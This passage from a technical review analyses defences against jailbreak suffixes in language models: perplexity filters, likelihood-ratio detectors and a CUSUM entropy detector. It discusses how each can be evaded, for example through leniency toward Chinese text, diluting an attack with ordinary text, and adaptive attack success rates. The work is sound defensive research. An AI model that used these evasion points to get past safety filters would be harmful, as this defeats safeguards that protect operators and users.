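English queries had a rejection rate of 0.3%, three times the nominal 0.1%, perhaps because they differ from the text used for calibration. The rate was at least 17.3% for each of the eight other languages in Latin script and at most 1.0% for each of the four languages in other scripts. An operator's overall false positive rate therefore depends on the mix of languages in its traffic.

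The corpus explains the first half of this pattern. Soldaini and colleagues restricted Dolma to English to match earlier training corpora, acknowledging that this reinforces the assumption that English is the default language. They used a classifier to score each web page for English and discarded pages below 0.5, which removed 61.7% of the data by size. Such filters still let some foreign text through. *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (2022) estimated that common "English" corpora contained between 300,000 and 406 million tokens of other languages. Such corpora therefore contain very little German from which to learn normal word pairs, and even less Finnish.

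Chinese is just as rare in the corpus, though. Soldaini and colleagues estimate that it accounts for about 0.06% of Dolma's documents. If rarity alone led to rejection, the filter would reject Chinese queries too.

Smoothing is part of the answer. The NLL of an unseen pair is the logarithm of C(a) + V, so it rises with the first token's count. German and Finnish words break into pieces such as "en" and "ta", which also occur very often in English text. If such a piece occurs a billion times, an unseen successor has an NLL of 20.7, and three unseen pairs in a window are enough for an alarm, as in the example above. A Chinese character might occur only 100,000 times in the corpus. An unseen successor then has an NLL of log(132,000), or 11.8. If each seen pair still has an NLL of 5.5, seven of the eight pairs in a window must be unseen to reach the threshold.

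In the extreme case, a string made entirely of tokens that never occur in the corpus would have a perplexity of exactly 32,000 and would pass the filter. This is because add-one smoothing treats every token as equally likely to follow a token that has no counts. That assumption is reasonable when there is no data, but the filter has no way to treat missing data as a reason to flag the text.

The tokenizer also has a large effect. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), which estimates the makeup of a tokenizer's training data from its merge rules, found no Chinese in the training data of the Llama tokenizer, which Llama 2 reuses. *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* (2023) reports that the tokenizer's vocabulary covers fewer than a thousand Chinese characters. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) explains that tokenizers of this type include a token for every possible byte and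 use these to spell out any character missing from the vocabulary.

Most Chinese characters take three bytes. The first indicates a three-byte character, and each of the other two can have only 64 values. If all 64 were equally common, a model that had learned only this format would have a perplexity of 64 on those two bytes, hundreds of times below the threshold. Other scripts and unusual symbols use the same byte tokens, so even an English corpus contains many examples of the format. The filter can therefore give a rare Chinese character a good score without any information about which characters usually appear next to it.

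*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) reports that the Llama tokenizer uses 1.46 tokens per character on Chinese text and 0.27 on English. If each character missing from the tokenizer's vocabulary takes three tokens, roughly a quarter of the characters in the Chinese text were missing. An eight-token window covers about 30 characters of English, or five or six words, but only five or six characters of Chinese.

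The tokenizer makes the problem worse for Latin-script languages. *SambaLingo* (2024) found that Llama 2 uses 2.70 tokens per word for Hungarian and 3.28 for Turkish, whereas Dolma's statistics imply about 1.3 for English web pages. A ten-word query might produce 13 tokens and six windows in English, but 27 tokens and 20 windows in Hungarian, and each window can raise an alarm. The Wikipedia text in Llama's training data covered 20 languages, including German and Polish but not Finnish, so Finnish words are probably split into especially short and arbitrary pieces. But token count cannot be the main cause of rejection, because Arabic and Thai take more than four tokens per word, and languages outside the Latin script were hardly affected.

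Boreiko and colleagues suggest that the languages with high rates are morphologically hard, meaning that they express a lot of grammar by changing the forms of words. They cite *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (2024), in which Arnett and Bergen found that models predict languages such as Turkish less well than languages such as English. But Arnett and Bergen also found that the gap shrank most when the languages had equivalent amounts of training data, adjusted for how many bytes each needs to convey the same information. They concluded that no language is harder to learn because of its morphology.

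Their way of equalising the data is open to dispute. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) argues that counts of characters, tokens or words do not reliably measure how much information a corpus contains, since morphology and tokenization affect all of them. The imbalance in Dolma is so large that such corrections hardly matter. Rich morphology may make the shortage worse, because a small sample of Finnish will contain only a few of the forms each word can take. Yet the filter also rejected more than half the queries in Polish, which forms words in broadly the same way as German and Russian, so a lack of text is the simpler explanation.

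The 0.0% rejection rate for Chinese could therefore mean either that the normal model predicts Chinese well or that it is too vague to distinguish abnormal Chinese from normal Chinese. An operator can easily check which by shuffling the tokens of legitimate queries and scoring the result. Shuffled English should set off many alarms. If shuffled Chinese passes as readily as real Chinese, the filter provides no protection in that language. The published rates cover only legitimate queries, so they cannot settle the question, but the arithmetic above gives good reason to expect the filter to be lenient on Chinese.

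Changing the tokenizer would change these results. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) compared three recent tokenizers and found that the rate of byte fallback depends on what the vocabulary covers, not on the language itself. A newer tokenizer would give most Chinese characters their own tokens and use byte fallback mainly for rare ones. But a vocabulary of 150,000 allows 22.5 billion pairs, so a trillion tokens would average only about 44 observations per pair, and add-one smoothing would assign a larger share of the probability to pairs that never occur. This might raise the rejection rate for Chinese, even though the tokens would fit the language better.

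### Results under adaptive attack

The filter should easily catch suffixes from an attacker who ignores it, since they contain so many unseen pairs. Boreiko and colleagues adapted popular attacks to the filter and found that success rates against modern safety-tuned models were lower than earlier papers had suggested. The strongest attack still had an average success rate of 0.82 with the filter, compared with 0.89 without it. Attacks that search directly over tokens did significantly better than more recent ones in which a language model writes the jailbreak.

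A separate test compared the bigram table with the defended model's own perplexity as a filter. On 50 harmful queries to Llama-2-7B, either filter reduced the attack's success rate from 0.90 to 0.62.

The evidence is weak, however. A rate of 0.62 is 31 successes out of 50, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.48 to 0.74, so the test could have missed a sizeable difference between the filters. The search against Llama's own perplexity was also allowed fewer steps. With more steps it might have succeeded more often, and the neural filter would then have been the weaker of the two.

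The median attack did require 4.4 times as much computation against Llama's own perplexity as against the bigram filter, about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations compared with 5.2 × 10¹⁶. *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, an earlier workshop version of the study, included the attacker's computing budget in the threat model alongside perplexity. In the later version, Boreiko and colleagues regard the extra computation needed to attack a neural filter as mere obscurity. In their view, it makes the search for an attack more laborious but does not make the filter harder to evade in principle, so it should not count in the defence's favour.

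Much of practical security works by making attacks take more effort. Websites, for example, store passwords with deliberately slow functions so that guessing them takes longer. A defence that discourages attackers with little hardware or patience is useful even if a determined laboratory can get past it.

The reply is sound in general but weak at this scale. At 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible rate for one data-centre processor, the median attack takes about 9 minutes against the table and 38 minutes against Llama's own perplexity. Half an hour of rented computing costs a dollar or two, and a successful prompt can be reused indefinitely. The difference matters more to someone who needs thousands of separate jailbreaks, since 10,000 of them would take about 6,400 processor-hours instead of 1,400. An operator can reasonably count the extra computation as a small benefit, particularly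 since the defended model has to process the prompt anyway, but should not rely on it to keep anyone out.

A stricter threshold is the more direct way to make evasion harder. Any prompt that passes a stricter filter also passes a looser one, so tightening can only reduce the attacker's options. Halving the threshold to about 19,000 lowers the maximum total NLL of an eight-token window by 5.5. In the worked example, a threshold of 10,000 would allow one unseen pair per window instead of two. But a single misplaced token in a benign prompt often produces two unseen pairs, so the filter would start to flag isolated typos and unusual names. Tightening could also only raise the rejection rates for German, Polish and Finnish, which are already between 29% and 69% at the lenient setting.

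## Dividing by a second model

A single model gives a low probability to anything hard to predict, whether it is an attack, a surname or a typing error. A likelihood ratio discounts whatever a second model finds equally hard. As in the bank example, its logarithm is a difference between two NLLs:

log LR(x) = NLL_normal(x) − NLL_comparison(x)

If both models assign a surname a negative log-probability of 12, the surname adds nothing to the score because the two values cancel. The Neyman-Pearson guarantee holds only if the comparison model matches the distribution of real anomalies, so the detector's performance depends heavily on which comparison model the operator chooses.

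### Foreign data that looks more normal than normal data

Interest in ratios grew after the house-number result mentioned earlier. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reported that result for Glow, a model that computes exact densities for images, and measured NLL in bits per colour value. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits and the house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image contains 3,072 colour values, so the average NLL of a house-number image was about 3,300 bits lower.

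A model trained on pictures of clothing made the same mistake with handwritten digits (1.83 bits, against 2.96 for clothing), and so did two other kinds of generative model. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the photographs than to house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model. The narrow bell curve inside a wide one, described earlier, is a one-dimensional example of this effect.

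In text, length alone can cause a reversal. Zhang and colleagues treated online discussion posts from 20 Newsgroups as normal and short film-review sentences from SST-2 as anomalous. Scoring each text by its likelihood under Llama 2 gave an AUROC of 0.008, an almost perfect ranking in the wrong order. The score was the probability of the whole text, and the posts are much longer than the sentences. Suppose a post has 300 tokens with a mean NLL of 2.5, and a review sentence has 20 tokens with a mean of 4.5. The totals are 750 and 90, so the post looks far more anomalous even though its tokens are easier to predict on average. When the anomalies were full-length film reviews, the AUROC was 0.755.

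Perplexity filters average over tokens, which removes most of this effect, so the figure of 0.008 is evidence against summed likelihoods but little evidence against perplexity. A ratio can rank texts correctly even when likelihoods are summed. For example, if fitting a model to newsgroup posts lowers the post's mean NLL to 2.2 and raises the sentence's to 4.8, the summed log-ratios are −90 for the post and +6 for the sentence.

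### What each comparison model cancels

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) tried to make a system that identifies bacteria from DNA recognise sequences from unknown classes. They trained a network on 250-letter sequences from ten known classes, but its likelihood distinguished these from classes discovered later with an AUROC of only 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria and can be similar in unrelated ones.

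Their comparison model had the same architecture and learned from the same sequences after random mutations, typically to 10–20% of the letters. The mutations were meant to destroy the patterns specific to the known bacteria while leaving the overall composition roughly intact. If the background and the specific patterns are independent, then

p(x) = p × p(specific patterns)

and when both models predict the background equally well, the first factor drops out of the ratio. The AUROC rose to 0.755. For clothing against digits, where the background was literally the black area around the object, it rose from 0.089 to 0.994. Ren and colleagues usually chose the mutation rate with the help of a different set of anomalies, though they found that simulated ones could serve.

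They also trained a classifier to tell normal inputs from mutated ones. Steinwart and colleagues' result implies that an ideal classifier of this kind ranks inputs exactly as the ratio does, but the trained classifier scored 0.455 on the digits, worse than guessing. A classifier can separate the training inputs using any feature that reveals the mutations, and real anomalies may lack that feature. The two generative models, by contrast, each have to model the whole input.

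A file compressor can also serve as the comparison model. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, noticed that image models give high likelihood to simple images. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between likelihood and compressed file size was stronger than −0.9. A compressor that stores an input in L bits implies a probability of 2 to the power −L, so they subtracted the file size from the NLL in bits:

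S(x) = NLL(x) − L(x)

Subtracting the file size corrects for complexity and needs no second round of training. With Glow, it raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950. It helps much less when the anomalies are as complex as the normal data. For CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of similar complexity but different subjects, the AUROC rose from 0.582 to 0.736 with Glow and from 0.526 to 0.535 with another model.

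Serrà and colleagues suggested that text compressors could also serve as the second model. This seems unpromising for short prompts, because a general-purpose compressor saves space mainly by exploiting repetition, and an 80-character question contains hardly any. The compressor would use nearly the same number of bits for every character, so the result would be close to an ordinary perplexity filter.

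Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, adapted the mutation idea to requests for digital assistants. They replaced about half the words in legitimate requests with random words, so "set an alarm for seven tomorrow" might become "set purple alarm for the cancel". They then trained a small network on the altered requests to serve as the comparison model. It can learn which words are common but little about how they fit together.

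They tested this on two datasets. ROSTD contains about 4,600 sentences that people wrote to fall outside an assistant's functions, such as "how much did I spend yesterday". For SNIPS, they withheld whole categories of request from training and treated those as anomalous. The AUROC depended on how they drew the replacement words:

| Replacement words | ROSTD | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain likelihood) | 0.954 | 0.817 |
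| All words equally likely | 0.947 | 0.900 |
| In proportion to frequency | 0.936 | 0.940 |
| In proportion to the square root of frequency | 0.964 | 0.927 |

The kind of noise that worked best on SNIPS worked worst on ROSTD. By AUROC, two of the three likelihood ratios did worse than plain likelihood on ROSTD, although Gangal and colleagues state that ratios always outperformed it. At the threshold that catches 95% of anomalies, drawing noise words by frequency raised the reported false-alarm rate on ROSTD from 19% to 42%. An operator without sample anomalies cannot tell which kind of noise to use.

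Perplexity filters implicitly use a uniform reference distribution. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* makes this distribution explicit by modelling each token of an adversarial suffix as a uniform random draw from the N printable tokens in the vocabulary. Its algorithm labels every token as normal or adversarial, choosing the labels that minimise a total. Each normal token adds its NLL to the total, each adversarial token adds log N + μ, and each switch between labels adds λ.

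The default settings are λ = 20 and μ = −1. If N is 50,000, log N is 10.8 and the penalty for marking a token as adversarial is 9.8. Marking a 20-token suffix at the end of a prompt requires one switch, so the detector marks it only if its total NLL exceeds 9.8 × 20 + 20 = 216, or 10.8 per token, which makes it as improbable as random tokens. A lone typo in mid-sentence requires two switches and would need an NLL of nearly 50, so in practice the detector never marks it.

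With the smallest version of GPT-2, the method correctly classified all 107 requests with suffixes and all 107 without. It also found 98% of the individual suffix tokens. But the clean prompts were harmful requests in plain English, so the result is little evidence about performance on ordinary traffic. Even for prompts of that kind, zero false alarms in 107 is compatible with a false positive rate of nearly 3%. A uniform comparison model also does not correct for legitimate text that is hard to predict because it is unusual.

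### A fine-tuned model and its parent

Zhang and colleagues use much the same pairing as the bank example. Their comparison model is a pretrained language model, and their normal model is a copy fine-tuned on the system's domain. This assumes that anomalies are ordinary human language from outside the domain. The division leaves the effect of fine-tuning, which should raise the probability of texts like those in the domain relative to others.

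Many operators already have both models. For most of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. An operator who does the same can store one model and switch off the added weights to compute the second NLL, but still has to run each prompt through the network twice.

Far-OOD tests use anomalies from an entirely different source than the normal data. With 20 Newsgroups as the normal data, the ratio from the seven-billion-parameter (7B) Llama 2 model achieved an AUROC of 1.000 against the short review sentences, the full-length reviews and several other collections. An earlier method, which measured distances between a smaller model's internal representations of texts, had already scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on these collections, so the ratio improved on it only slightly, if at all.

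Near-OOD tests are harder because the anomalies come from the same domain and differ only in what the user wants. The ratio cut FPR95 from 17% under plain likelihood to 2% on ROSTD, and from 39% to 3% on SNIPS. On CLINC150, which has 150 categories of legitimate requests, it cut FPR95 only from 54% to 38%. The AUROC there was a respectable 0.917, but an operator who wanted to catch 95% of the anomalies would also flag 38% of legitimate requests. A 13-billion-parameter model did no better. A method that also used the category labels reached an FPR95 of 9%, so an assistant with many functions may need more than a ratio.

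The paper's notation suggests that its plain-likelihood baseline uses the pretrained model. If so, some of the ratio's advantage may come from fine-tuning alone. The fine-tuned model's likelihood, without division, would be a better baseline for judging what the comparison model adds.

### Scoring the question or the answer

Zhang and colleagues then tried to detect questions outside a specialist model's field. The specialists were Llama 2 models fine-tuned for mathematics, law and medicine. For each question, the specialist generated an answer, and the researchers calculated ratios for the question alone, the answer alone, the two together, and the answer given the question. The foreign questions in these examples come from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and PIQA, a set of everyday practical problems. The figures are AUROCs:

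| Specialist | Foreign questions | Question alone | Answer alone | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | SQuAD | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics | PIQA | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Law | SQuAD | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Law | PIQA | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Medicine | SQuAD | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Medicine | PIQA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.25 |

Scoring only the question often fails, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to questions being short and carrying little information. That would explain an AUROC near 0.5, but an AUROC of 0.21 means that the score systematically ranks foreign questions as more normal than in-distribution ones. Length could be the cause. If training a model to write answers makes it slightly worse at predicting every question, the summed ratio grows with each token. A paragraph-long mathematics problem would then look more anomalous than "Who offered Issac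 his daughter?" Dividing the summed ratio by the number of tokens would test this.

Generated answers can help because a specialist model often treats a question from outside its field as if it belonged to that field. When asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, the mathematics model calculated that 30 of 50 states is 60% and gave 30 as its final answer. When asked about Isaac's daughter, it repeated one sentence over and over.

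Zhang and colleagues conclude that the answer alone consistently works best, but their full results are more mixed. The answer given the question did better for mathematics, and the question alone had the highest AUROC for medicine. The answer alone was still the safest choice, since its AUROC never fell appreciably below 0.5, while each of the other three scores fell below 0.21 in at least one test.

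There is a mathematical reason to distrust a score based on the probability of the answer given the question. The fine-tuned model generated the answer, so on average it gives that answer at least as much probability as its parent does. The expected log-ratio is minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models' answers, which measures how much they differ and is never negative. The score therefore ranks questions by how much fine-tuning changed the answers. That change need not be larger inside the specialist's field than outside it, and for the law model the order was almost completely reversed.

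Scoring answers also makes the detector an output monitor, which can decide only after the system has responded. The operator therefore has to spend compute on each response and hold it back until the check is complete.

### Spam that is not written like ordinary language

Spam filtering resembles attack detection in that the senders want to get past the filter. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the normal model on legitimate messages only and used its pretrained parent for comparison. They then repeated the test with a comparison model fine-tuned on spam. The AUROCs for the 7B model were:

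| Collection | Plain likelihood | Ratio without spam data | Ratio with spam data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | 0.721 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| Ling-Spam | 0.552 | 0.967 | 0.998 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.998 |
| SMS | 0.960 | 0.866 | 1.000 |

The ratio without spam data cut FPR95 from 80% to 4% on the Enron emails but raised it from 9% to 49% on the text messages. The 13B model did even worse on the text messages, with an AUROC of 0.810.

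Zhang and colleagues attribute the SMS result to deliberate misspellings, which spammers use to avoid filters. Suppose a message full of words like "pr1ze" and "cl4im" has a mean NLL of 8.0 under the pretrained model and 8.1 under the fine-tuned one, while a legitimate message on an unusual subject has 4.0 and 4.3. Plain likelihood ranks the spam as more suspicious, but the ratio ranks the legitimate message higher, because its NLLs differ by 0.3 and the spam's by only 0.1. Both models assign the misspellings low probability, so the ratio cancels the feature that distinguishes the spam. The SpamAssassin emails also break the natural-language assumption, because they contain long technical headers.

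This explanation is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it by correcting the spelling and scoring the messages again. Length may also have contributed. If promotional messages are longer than texts between friends, a summed NLL will flag them for their length alone, which will make plain likelihood look like a better detector than it is.

Fitting the comparison model to spam solves the problem on all four collections, but the operator must already have examples of what the detector is meant to find. An operator with such examples could also train an ordinary classifier. A support vector machine, a technique from the 1990s, reached 0.997 on the text messages. The test spam came from the same collections as the training spam, so these figures do not measure performance after spammers change their methods.

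The garbled suffix in the bank example dropped in the ranking for the same reason. An operator who replaces a perplexity filter with this ratio may catch more fluent, off-topic requests but fewer garbled ones.

### Can a perfect model of normal inputs be enough?

All these methods use imperfect models, but Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that a better normal model would not make the comparison model unnecessary, because the density of continuous data depends on how the data are represented.

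Suppose a machine makes cubes whose sides are spread evenly between 1 and 2 centimetres. The density of the side length is the same for every cube, so no cube seems unusual. If an inspector records volume v instead, the density becomes 1 / (3v^(2/3)), which is 0.33 for the smallest cubes and 0.083 for the largest. The largest cubes now seem four times as unusual, although only the measurement has changed.

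Le Lan and Dinh prove more generally that, for almost any ranking of the data, some reversible change of variables makes the density produce that ranking. They also show how to swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The two-sided typicality test has the same weakness.

They argue from the principle that, with a perfect model and unlimited data, whether a detector flags an object should not depend on how the object is described. They concede that people rarely choose a description to mislead a detector, but reply that default descriptions, such as the pixels from a camera, result from choices engineers made for other purposes. A density ratio satisfies the principle, though someone still has to supply the second density. In the cube example, changing from side length to volume multiplies both densities by the same factor, which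 cancels in the ratio.

Text is discrete, so a prompt has a probability instead of a density. Replacing each token with an ID number leaves every probability unchanged, so the trick with the cubes does not work. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge this but point out that people still make arbitrary decisions about which texts count as different, for example through tokenization or the choice of language.

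Suppose 1% of a bank's messages report a lost card, in 1,000 equally common wordings, and another 1% are one fixed sentence that an app inserts when the customer presses a button. Each lost-card wording has a probability of 0.00001, while the fixed sentence has a probability of 0.01. The NLL of each lost-card message is therefore 6.9 higher, although a detector that worked on meanings would treat the two kinds of message alike because they are equally common. Dividing by a second model's probability removes this penalty if the second model spreads its probability over the lost-card wordings in the same way.

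Per-token averages also depend on the tokenizer, but if the probabilities of whole texts stay the same, a new tokenizer can change only the size of an average log-ratio, not its sign. A detector with a threshold of zero would therefore flag the same texts as before, but one with any other threshold might not.

Even a perfect model of normal text cannot guarantee anomaly detection. Suppose customers send each of two messages once in a million, and attackers use one of them in a tenth of all attacks and never use the other. A perfect normal model gives both messages the same score, but their likelihood ratios are 100,000 and 0. Improving the normal model cannot reveal this difference, because it depends on what attackers send. Le Lan and Dinh cite a related proof that no test can beat chance against a completely unspecified set of anomalies. This limit still applies with a comparison model,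 but to use one the operator must state an assumption about the anomalies that others can check.

### Tests on jailbreaks

*Blink of an eye* (2025) tested a likelihood ratio on jailbreaks, but with a different pair of models. Its normal model was aligned, meaning trained to behave as its developers intend, and its comparison model was unaligned. The idea is that a jailbreak should make text more probable under the unaligned model than under the aligned one. The legitimate inputs came from UltraChat, a large set of dialogues, and XSTest, a set of harmless questions that models often refuse by mistake.

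At a false positive rate of 1%, the ratio caught between 0% and 7.7% of jailbreaks when computed on the prompt and between 0% and 10% when computed on the response, depending on the type of jailbreak. Flagging inputs at random would catch 1%. The likelihood under the aligned model alone did much better on some types, catching up to 58% with prompts and 57% with responses. XSTest makes the task harder because its questions resemble harmful requests, but plain likelihood caught more jailbreaks with the same legitimate inputs.

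These results do not settle how well a ratio would work if its normal model were fitted to a system's own traffic. Zhang and colleagues tested that ratio on foreign topics, spam and questions, but not on jailbreaks. Their near-OOD results give some reason to think it would flag role play sent to a bank's assistant, though it might be just as likely to flag a request for a recipe. A jailbreak written in the style of a customer's question would be harder to detect.

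An attacker who knows about the ratio can also lower it by adding ordinary text. Suppose a 100-token jailbreak has an average log-ratio of 1.7 per token and ordinary customer questions average −1.0. If these averages stay the same when the texts are combined, adding 170 tokens of ordinary questions brings the average for the whole prompt to zero. Scoring short windows would make this harder, but Zhang and colleagues scored only whole texts and did not test attackers who adapt to the ratio.

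## Using the system prompt as the baseline

Every request to a deployed assistant opens with a system prompt, the fixed instructions that the operator puts before the user's message. A bank's might begin "You help customers with questions about accounts and cards." Users cannot change this text, and the model has to process it anyway. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues use it as the reference for the user's message. Their detector, CPD Online (for change-point detection), measures the model's uncertainty over the system prompt and raises an alarm if uncertainty rises during the user's message and stays high. They expect this pattern from machine-generated adversarial suffixes but not from ordinary requests.

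### From entropy to a running sum

The NLL of a token depends on which token actually came. Next-token entropy depends only on how widely the model had spread its prediction beforehand:

H_t = −Σ p(v | x₁, …, x_t−1) log p(v | x₁, …, x_t−1)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. This is the expected NLL of the next token. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 whichever arrives, while the NLL is either 0.11 or 2.30.

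The detector computes the entropy at each position in the system prompt and takes the median, μ. For the spread, it takes the median absolute deviation (the median distance from μ) and multiplies it by 1.4826, which makes the result, σ, match the standard deviation for data that follow a bell curve. With entropies of 0.5, 1.4, 2.0, 2.7 and 6.0, μ is 2.0, the median distance is 0.7 and σ is 1.04. The outlier of 6.0 has little influence on either. Each token of the user's message then gets a standardised score:

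Z_t = (H_t − μ) / σ

A single high score means little, so the detector keeps a running total called a CUSUM (cumulative sum), a method from 1954 that also appears in work on backdoors, where it runs over a model's reasoning:

W_t = max(0, W_t−1 + Z_t − k)

The total starts at zero and can never fall below it. The slack, k, is an amount subtracted at every step, and the main experiments set it to 0. An alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold, h. Here is a message of seven tokens with μ = 2.0, σ = 1.0, k = 0 and h = 3:

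| Token | Entropy | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| 7 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 5.3 |

The detector raises the alarm at token 6. It estimates that the suffix began at token 3, the first token after W was last zero. The obvious jump is at token 4, but token 3 happened to be slightly above the baseline. With a slack of 0.5, the estimate would be token 4 and the alarm would come at token 7.

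The highest value of W equals the largest sum of Z − k over any unbroken stretch of the message. A CUSUM is therefore like a windowed filter whose window length adapts to the message and which sums values instead of averaging them. Alshaalan and Rodrigues's conference poster shows a threshold of 43.9 for LLaMA-2-7B. To reach this threshold on its own, a 20-token suffix must average 2.2 units above the baseline, while a 100-token suffix needs only 0.44. In the poster's plots, W rises abruptly for Greedy Coordinate Gradient suffixes and gradually for fluent ones.

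### A benchmark that perplexity cannot solve

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector on six open-weight chat models. For each model they assembled 1,012 attacks, each a harmful request with a suffix. Greedy Coordinate Gradient and AutoDAN supplied 200 each, as did AutoDAN-HGA, a genetic algorithm that recombines the best candidates. Another 312 came from AdvPrompter, which trains a small language model to write suffixes, and 100 from BEAST, which uses beam search to extend several candidates in parallel.

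Half of the 1,012 legitimate prompts came from TyDiQA, a collection of questions in many languages, and half from OpenOrca, a collection of instructions. Alshaalan and Rodrigues sampled them to match the perplexity distribution of the AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and BEAST attacks. As intended, whole-prompt perplexity performed at about chance level on this benchmark, with AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.51.

Thresholds were set on four fifths of the data and tested on the rest, rotating through five such splits. The main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of attacks caught). Half the prompts are attacks, so a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67.

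| Model | Best windowed filter, F1 | CPD Online, F1 | Best windowed filter, AUROC | CPD Online, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

CPD Online had a higher F1 than the windowed filter on all six models, but on Vicuna-7B its lead was only 0.001 and its AUROC was lower. The table favors the filter by showing the best of five window lengths for each model, but the filter was at a disadvantage because it used fixed windows instead of sliding ones. CPD Online's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.11 across the five splits, so the smaller leads may be noise. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.02 in splits of 400 prompts,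 which suggests that some splits were harder than others.

Length is a more serious concern, because matching perplexity equalises the average NLL but not the number of tokens, and a CUSUM adds up the excess over all tokens. If a 40-token question and a 120-token attack both average 0.4 units above the baseline, their totals are about 16 and 48, and only the attack passes the threshold of 43.9. If the benchmark's attacks are longer than its questions, some of CPD Online's advantage would come from length alone. Ranking the same prompts by token count would show how much.

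Alshaalan and Rodrigues also raised the perplexity of the legitimate prompts to two and three times its original level, setting new thresholds each time. CPD Online's mean F1 stayed at about 0.82, while that of the best windowed filters fell from 0.77 to 0.74. CPD Online lost this lead on unfamiliar attacks. When the threshold was set on four attack families and tested on the fifth, its mean F1 was 0.47, compared with 0.48 for windowed perplexity. Much of the drop from 0.8 came from class imbalance, since each test set had 1,012 legitimate prompts but at most 312 attacks, so false alarms lowered F1 more. In a version of this test with k = −0.5, both methods still had AUROCs near 0.9, and CPD Online had a slightly higher F1.

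### Where the alarm goes off

On LLaMA-2-7B, 79.6% of the prompts that triggered CPD Online were attacks in which the alarm came inside the suffix. The other 20.4% were legitimate prompts, so no attack triggered it before the suffix began. For windowed filters, attacks with an alarm inside the suffix made up between 17% and 46% of the prompts that triggered them, partly because many of their alarms came from windows that straddled the start of the suffix.

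The high threshold explains part of this. A 15-token request would have to average 2.9 units above the baseline to set off an alarm before its suffix began, whereas a windowed filter can react to a single odd window. The percentages also describe where the alarm came, which can be well into the suffix. They don't measure how close the estimated onset was to the true one, which matters to a reviewer who wants to cut out the suffix.

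### What the system prompt contributes

The detector does not change the model's weights, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues call it training-free. But they chose h using labelled examples of both attacks and legitimate prompts, so the system prompt is only part of the reference.

With k = 0, the median is the only number from the baseline that affects which prompts the detector flags. Dividing every deviation by σ also divides every total by σ, so the ranking of prompts stays the same, and tuning h on labelled prompts compensates for the change in scale.

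The slack experiments also test that median, because subtracting k from every score has the same effect as raising μ by kσ. Lowering the baseline by half a unit (k = −0.5) improved F1 on all six models, from 0.77 to 0.85 on Vicuna-7B, from 0.80 to 0.86 on Vicuna-13B, and by about 0.01 on the other four. Raising it by half a unit reduced F1 to 0.71 and 0.70 on the two Vicuna models, worse than windowed perplexity. The system prompt's median was therefore not the best available centre for any of the six. A slack of −0.5 also adds half a unit per token to text that matches the baseline exactly, so the improvement may again reflect length. Alshaalan and Rodrigues treat negative slack as a sensitivity check because classical CUSUM does not allow it.

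An operator already needs legitimate prompts to set the threshold, and could take the median from those rather than from the system prompt. The study does not compare the two. Attackers cannot contaminate the system prompt, and it exists before the first customer writes in. However, a short system prompt is a small sample. If entropies roughly follow a bell curve, the median of 25 tokens has a standard error of about 0.25σ. An error that size adds 25 units over a 100-token message, more than half the threshold of 43.9, and no single threshold can correct for it at every message length.

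Another experiment, on LLaMA-2-7B, separated the effect of accumulation from that of entropy. The figures are F1 scores:

| Signal | Highest single token | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.734 | 0.874 |
| Entropy | 0.699 | 0.818 |

Accumulation made a larger difference than the choice between NLL and entropy, but NLL beat entropy with or without accumulation. NLL's advantage makes sense because entropy doesn't depend on which token appears. After "What is my account", a model may assign nearly all the probability to "number" or "balance". If a suffix supplies "Sieben" instead, the NLL is very high, while the entropy at that position is low.

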